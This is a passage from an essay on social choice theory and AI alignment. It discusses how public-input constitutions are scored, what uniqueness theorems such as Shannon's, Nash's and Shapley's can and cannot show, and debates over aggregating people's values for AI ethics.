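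Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score was the probability that a member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the probability that a member of the other group did. If one group were twice as large as the other, a statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller would have about 87 per cent support overall, but its score would be 0.67. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have passed.

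The score looks like a Nash product, with groups in place of people and agreement in place of utility. Like Nash's rule, it stops a large group's numbers from making up for a small group's objections. But it doesn't record how strongly anyone objects. It also violates a condition much like Arrow independence, because the groups depend on how people voted on other statements, so votes about politeness can change whether a statement about privacy passes.

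The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution contained as many ideas as the one Anthropic already used. They then trained two models that were identical except for which constitution they were trained on. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

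*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The score softens this by requiring support in both groups, but some people the constitution governs will have voted against parts of it.

Even people who agree on every principle can disagree about what to do. Ann, Ben and Cal might all vote for "be candid" and "protect people's privacy", but when the two conflict, Ann and Ben put candour first and Cal puts privacy first. Their unanimous votes leave the choice between X and Y as open as before. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that settling them will need much more human input.

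*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds the same gap when human annotators apply written principles, because each annotator has to decide which principle takes priority. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* reports that most of the teams that answered OpenAI's call for public input also produced lists of principles, and that it isn't obvious what an AI should do when two principles conflict.

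A longer document has room to address such conflicts. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes as 22,000 words long and arranged in sections instead of a simple list. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training. If a document like this sets a fixed order of priority, people can inspect and dispute that order. Where it leaves a decision to the model's judgement, they can find out how the model weighs their interests only by studying its behaviour.

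### Fair procedures

Another response is to align AI with whatever principles fair processes produce, as Gabriel (2025) proposes in *A Matter of Principle*, a talk on a paper written with Geoff Keeling. Gabriel argues that "helpful, honest and harmless" is an inadequate target for AI because it gives too little guidance when several people are involved and too little weight to the need to justify a system to those it affects.

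One candidate for such a process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that the public can examine principles more easily than a large set of decisions about particular cases. Haas, Wong and colleagues suggest in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that because real agreements take a lot of time and resources, AI systems should use shortcuts to approximate what the people affected would agree to.

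These proposals have an advantage over a bare voting rule. Cal may accept a decision he dislikes if the process gave him a fair hearing and others had to answer his reasons. But a process needs a way to end when people still disagree. If it ends with a vote, the choice of voting rule matters again, and if everyone must consent, the disagreement point does too. An AI that predicts what people would agree to has to assume some answer to these questions, even if nobody wrote it down. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that none of the current methods they consider (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI) gives a model's morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

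### The case against preferences

All three theorems start from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong place to start. A preference for Y over X leaves out the reason for it. Two people may both dislike free answers, one because they seem rude and the other because they seem dangerous, and a developer should respond differently to each. People's values may also be impossible to measure on one scale, in which case no single utility function represents them. And expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine which ones are acceptable, so a consistent wish to humiliate a neighbour counts as much as any other.

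Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. A librarian's duties, for example, don't change with each visitor's tastes. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) makes the related proposal that AI should follow the shared norms of the society around it and adapt as they change. Hadfield thinks a fixed document such as a constitution is not enough.

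This is a strong objection to treating annotators' picks as a complete record of what people value, but a weaker one to aggregation. Ann and Cal could both accept that an assistant should be candid and should not endanger third parties, and still disagree about whether X meets that standard. If they have to settle it by a vote, May's theorem applies, because people can vote on considered judgements as easily as on tastes. The objection is stronger against Harsanyi's and Nash's theorems, which require a precise utility for every option, because some people can't give one.

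Preferences also provide a check on whoever writes the standards. A developer could describe an assistant's role in a way most users would reject, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them.

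## When a uniqueness theorem is evidence that a rule is natural

A uniqueness theorem seems to give developers a reason beyond personal taste for choosing an aggregation rule. If only one rule satisfies several reasonable axioms, perhaps it is the natural way to combine preferences, meaning that people who start from different ideas of fairness have good reason to settle on it.

### Shannon's axioms and the length of codes

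The best precedent comes from information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon looked for a measure of how uncertain we are about the next symbol in a message when we know each symbol's probability *p*. He set three conditions. Small changes in the probabilities should change the measure only slightly. If all the symbols are equally likely, having more of them should mean more uncertainty. And if we learn the symbol in two stages, the uncertainty of the first stage plus the expected uncertainty of the second should equal the total. Apart from the choice of unit, only −Σ *p* log *p*, which Shannon called *entropy*, meets all three conditions.

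Suppose the symbols A, B, C and D have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.75 bits. We get the same total if we learn the symbol in two stages. Learning whether it is A gives 1 bit. Half the time it isn't A, and learning which of the other three it is gives another 1.5 bits, so the average total is 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 bits.

The formula that these axioms single out also answers a practical question that played no part in choosing them, which is how few 0s and 1s we need per symbol, on average, to write long messages. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the average is 1.75 digits per symbol, and Shannon's work on coding implies that no unambiguous code has a lower average.

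Someone who thinks uniqueness theorems reveal natural rules can argue that they do so for preferences too. People propose conditions such as anonymity and neutrality separately, each for its own appeal. A careless list of conditions would usually leave many rules or none, so if a list leaves exactly one, and that rule is simple and useful, the result seems unlikely to be luck.

But this precedent supports the axioms less than it seems to. Shannon wrote that the uniqueness theorem only made the definition more plausible, and that the definition's real justification lay in its implications. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi weakened the condition about stages, requiring only that the uncertainties of two unrelated messages add up. A family of measures then qualifies, including one that gives 1.54 bits for the four symbols. No unambiguous code averages as few as 1.54 digits per symbol, so Shannon's measure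 is the right one for code length. But another member of Rényi's family is the right one for estimating how many guesses someone needs to find a secret. Shannon's entropy is therefore natural for a particular purpose, and we know that purpose from the result about codes.

### Why a proof can't strengthen its premises

The first argument against inferring that a rule is natural from a uniqueness theorem is that a valid proof adds nothing to its premises. The rule is therefore at least as contestable as the theorem's weakest axiom, and usually more so, because doubts about the axioms accumulate. Suppose someone thinks each of four axioms has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all four are correct is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. To be 80 per cent confident in all four, they would need to be about 95 per cent confident in each.

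The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one consideration supports all four axioms, they may be all right or all wrong, and the chance that they are all correct could be as high as 80 per cent. If at most one of them can be wrong, the chance is only 20 per cent. Arrow's theorem also has four conditions, and no rule can satisfy them all. Someone who gave each condition 80 per cent and multiplied would still arrive at 41 per cent, because judging axioms one at a time doesn't reveal how they interact.

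The number of axioms also depends partly on how we state them. *Social choice and information* (2004) proves that every list of axioms that singles out a rule is equivalent to a list of exactly three axioms of a special "algebraic" kind. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) points out that we could merge anonymity and neutrality into a single symmetry axiom, or split any axiom into statements that each exclude one rule. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each of two independent axioms should be 64 per cent confident in the merged axiom. But if they judge the merged axiom by how reasonable it sounds, they may well be 80 per cent confident in it too, and so become more confident in the rule for no good reason.

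Uniqueness theorems are also easy to prove for rules that few people want. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are voting between policy X (answer freely) and policy Y (answer within limits), and nobody abstains. Two requirements that sound decent are that X wins if everyone votes for it, and that X never wins if anyone votes against it. The only rule that meets both is that Y wins unless everyone votes for X. The proof takes one line, because either everyone votes for X or someone votes against it. Exchanging X and Y in both requirements gives an equally valid theorem for the rule biased towards X.

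Endriss and Schmidtlein suggest a way to measure how remarkable it is when a list of axioms leaves only one rule. In their example, two people vote between two options without abstaining, so there are 81 possible rules. Anonymity excludes 54 of them, neutrality 72 and positive responsiveness 68, for a total of 194 exclusions. Together the three axioms remove 80 rules, so the average excluded rule fails more than two axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein treat this overlap as making a theorem less surprising, since each axiom already excludes most rules by itself. Three unrelated filters of the same strength would have left about half a rule on average. The measure is only a rough guide, because it counts silly rules as heavily as sensible ones, but it suggests that a single remaining rule is not much of a coincidence and that support for the rule has to come from elsewhere.

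Sen raised a different problem when he objected that Harsanyi's utilities needn't measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote his description of the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows only that we can write a ranking with a certain formula. We can also write Nash's rule in more than one way, since taking logarithms turns the product of people's gains into a sum of logarithms without changing the ranking. Nash's theorem identifies an outcome, but it can't show that multiplying is more natural than adding. To answer Sen, Fleurbaey and Mongin had to bring in a measure of well-being from outside the theorem, much as the work on codes gave entropy a meaning outside Shannon's axioms.

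### What people learn from a uniqueness theorem

Proofs are useful because nobody can see every consequence of every axiom. Suppose Cal gives each of Nash's four axioms an independent 80 per cent chance of being correct, in the sense that the right bargaining rule satisfies it, but gives Nash's rule only a 10 per cent chance of being the right one. The chance that all four axioms are correct is then about 41 per cent. By the theorem, if there is exactly one right rule, it is Nash's rule precisely when all four axioms are correct, so the two probabilities should be equal. Cal must raise the first, lower the second, or do some of both, but the proof doesn't determine which.

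Endriss and Schmidtlein report a similar observation by Philippe Mongin. Mathematically, a list of axioms and the only rule that satisfies it are two descriptions of the same thing. The list is still useful because it can contain principles that are hard to see in the rule. For example, under the Borda rule, one person's ranking cancels out another person's opposite ranking, and a developer who fits a reward model to annotators' picks may never have asked whether it should.

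This makes axioms useful for explaining decisions to the people they affect. Ariel Procaccia's 2019 essay *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* proposes this use. However, *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) cites Procaccia's own argument that we can't rely on axioms directly for these explanations. For example, an axiom about unanimous groups explains very few results, because groups are rarely unanimous. Peters and colleagues, following earlier work by Cailloux and Endriss, therefore link several axioms in a chain to explain a result.

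For Ann, Ben and Cal, the winner follows from the axioms in a few steps. Ben ranks the policies X, Y, Z and Cal ranks them Z, Y, X, so by a *cancellation* axiom all three policies tie when only Ben and Cal vote. Ann alone would choose X. A version of population-consistency requires that when two groups' sets of winners overlap, the combined group chooses the options in both sets. Only X is in both, so X wins.

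Cal may have begun by saying that X is a terrible result, but he can now say which step he rejects. Cancellation assumes that his objection to X exactly offsets Ben's liking for it, which is false if free answers would bring strangers to Cal's door. This is a reason to reject cancellation whenever the stakes are unequal, and other people can assess it without sharing Cal's feelings about X.

Such explanations become unreadable when there are many options. Peters and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to explain a Borda result grows with the square of the number of options, so doubling the options takes about four times as many steps. They also show that, for a broad class of axioms, this is true of almost every profile, not just the worst ones. A chain covering a hundred possible answers would be too long to help Cal much.

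### Tests for a uniqueness theorem

A uniqueness theorem is evidence that its rule is natural only if there are reasons to accept the axioms apart from the result. Anyone who already likes a rule can search through its properties until some combination excludes every other rule. According to Endriss and Schmidtlein, William Thomson warns against this, and wants a study to start from the properties that matter rather than from the hope of a neat theorem about a favourite rule. A useful check is to ask whether someone who had never heard of the rule would have wanted the axiom.

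An axiom's consequences still matter. Pogge (2006) observes that people justify axioms largely by what follows from them, and denies that this is circular, because we start with firm views about some cases and choose axioms that fit them. An axiom that gives the right answer in cases everyone agrees about can then support a conclusion in a disputed case. The argument is circular only if the disputed conclusion is the main reason for accepting the axiom. It may be hard, though, to separate the support an axiom gets from its consequences from the support it gets from its intuitive appeal. Philosophers of set theory often distinguish the two, but Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue that the distinction there isn't precise enough to divide justification neatly.

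Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, also distinguishes the logical independence of axioms from their conceptual independence. Two axioms can express the same idea even if neither follows from the other. Counting them as two reasons for a rule would then count that idea twice.

Slightly weaker axioms should give nearly the same rule. An axiom usually starts as an intuition about certain situations, but its mathematical version applies to every situation, so the exact wording is nearly always stronger than the intuition supports. If weakening the wording adds only rules that differ from the original on close calls, the extra precision does no harm. Nascimento's approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem is a result of this kind, for small violations of the Pareto condition. But if weakening the wording adds rules that differ in ordinary cases,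 as happens when Rényi's condition replaces Shannon's, the choice of rule depends on a detail nobody had a firm view about.

A rule also gains support when it can be derived in unrelated ways. A second list of axioms adds less support than it seems to, because any two lists that single out the same rule are logically equivalent. The second derivation has to start from a different question. Entropy, for example, also arises in coding, and the Nash product also arises in the Nash programme, which asks where bargaining would lead. Even then, the agreement doesn't prove that the rule is fair, because simple formulas such as sums, products and averages appear throughout mathematics.

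A rule has a much weaker claim to be natural if equally plausible axioms select a different rule. The voting rules that elected A, B and C from the same 100 voters are a clear example, since each has its own characterization. A theorem can still be useful in such a case, but only with a reason why one list of axioms suits the decision better than the other. Anyone applying this test also has to look for rival rules, because a rule can pass easily if it is the only one mathematicians have studied.

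Finally, someone has to be able to observe the rule's inputs. A theorem may identify one function of people's utilities, or of their gains over a disagreement point, but leave open what those numbers are. Two developers who estimate them differently can then follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions.

### The Shapley value and explanations of predictions

The Shapley value shows how much the inputs can matter. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method of dividing credit among the members of a team in 1953. To find a member's share, we imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much the total rises when that member joins, and average these increases over every possible order.

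Endriss and Schmidtlein apply this method to axioms. With two voters and two options, we can use it to divide the credit for May's theorem by counting the rules each axiom excludes. Anonymity excludes 54 rules if it comes first, only 6 more if it comes second, after neutrality, and only 2 more if it comes last. Averaged over the six orders, anonymity accounts for about 21 of the 80 excluded rules, neutrality for 32 and positive responsiveness for 28 (rounding makes these add up to 81).

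Shapley proved that this is the only method that satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the total. Members who always contribute the same amount get the same share. A member who never adds anything gets nothing. If a team does two jobs, each member's share of the combined total is the sum of their shares from each job. In 1985, Peyton Young proved that it is also the only method that satisfies the first two axioms and a third, which requires that a member's share depend only on that member's own contributions and never fall when those contributions rise.

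Since 2017 the method has become a popular way to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. A model's features, such as a loan applicant's income and district, take the place of team members. Suppose a model approves people with high incomes and ignores where they live. Half of all applicants have high incomes, and in the data everyone with a high income lives in a rich district and nobody else does. The model gives one high earner a score of 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide.

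To divide the credit between income and district, we need to know what the model would predict from the district alone. The model never makes such a prediction, so we have to construct one. One method keeps the applicant's district and draws an income at random from all applicants. The average score stays at 0.5, so income gets all the credit and the district gets none. Another draws the income only from applicants in the same district, who all have high incomes. The average score then rises to 1, and income and district get 0.25 each.

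| Way to fill in the missing feature | Credit for income | Credit for district |
|---|---|---|
| Draw it from all applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Draw it from applicants who match on the known feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both explanations satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, but someone who wanted to know whether the lender discriminates by district could draw opposite conclusions from them. The first method describes what the model computes, and the second also reflects what each feature reveals about the other. Either could be right for some purpose, but we can't use the theorem to choose between them, because it assumes we already know what each part of the team would achieve without the rest. With an ordinary team, we could sometimes learn this by watching part of it work alone.

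### Social choice as a basis for AI ethics

Theorems about aggregation start from a preference profile, so someone must first decide whose preferences it contains and how to find out what they are. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) calls these decisions *standing* and *measurement*, and treats the choice of a rule, *aggregation*, as a third. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view, because different decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation lead to different ones. If so, AI designers cannot avoid choosing an ethical view by building a system that follows society's, such as one based on coherent extrapolated volition.

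If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, everyone else affected by its pollution has no standing. The effect needn't be small, since a study that Seth Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile could vary by 13 per cent depending on how such cars were programmed. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most elections exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, but they can't tell designers what they prefer.

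Designers also can't leave these questions to the system. If a group votes on who may vote, somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Seth Baum also considers the argument that a crowd is wiser than an individual. If three people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time. Whether the crowd helps depends on how good its members' judgement is, and we can't measure that by asking the crowd. For questions of fact, we can at least check the answers. For moral questions, the designer needs a prior view about which answers are better, but consulting the crowd was supposed to avoid relying on such a view.

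Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that social choice theory could help developers avoid naive mistakes. They expect a more deliberate approach to be fairer, produce more accurate feedback on questions of fact and win wider acceptance. Their programme also covers standing and measurement. Developers could borrow methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or let people elect representatives to give feedback. Other people could speak for small children and animals.

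Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply to Conitzer and colleagues that combining people's views "merely relocates" the moral questions. Their main example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, which is a reason to remove the post. It is also in the public domain and an important historical record, which are reasons to keep it. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the post wins two to one. If it judges each option only by its most decisive consideration, both options come out equally badly. A platform could poll its users instead, but they would have to weigh the same considerations, and the platform would have to decide which users to ask and how to combine their answers.

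Baum and Slavkovik also doubt that anonymity is always appropriate. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude pictures, whatever other people think. Sen's condition of *liberalism* gives individuals the final say over some matters, but he proved that no rule can give even two people such control and also satisfy the Pareto condition for every preference profile. A designer who values both conditions has to decide which to relax. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them, and revise them when the challenges are good. They don't conclude that developers should stop combining people's views.

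The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Conitzer and colleagues leave open who should participate and which rules to use, and their critics accept that some aggregation is necessary. Seth Baum's argument succeeds against designers who hope to abstain from ethics. It is a weaker reason for designers to impose their own ethical view because, as Baum acknowledges, they would still have to decide whether future people and animals count.

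Moving a moral question can also make it easier. Ann and Cal may never agree about X, but they might agree that each of them should have a say and that nobody should count twice. That will be harder once they know which rule favours whom. With the original preferences, Cal gets nothing from a majority vote, but he gets half of what he wants from Nash's rule if they would otherwise have no system, so he has good reason not to treat the choice between the rules as a technical matter.
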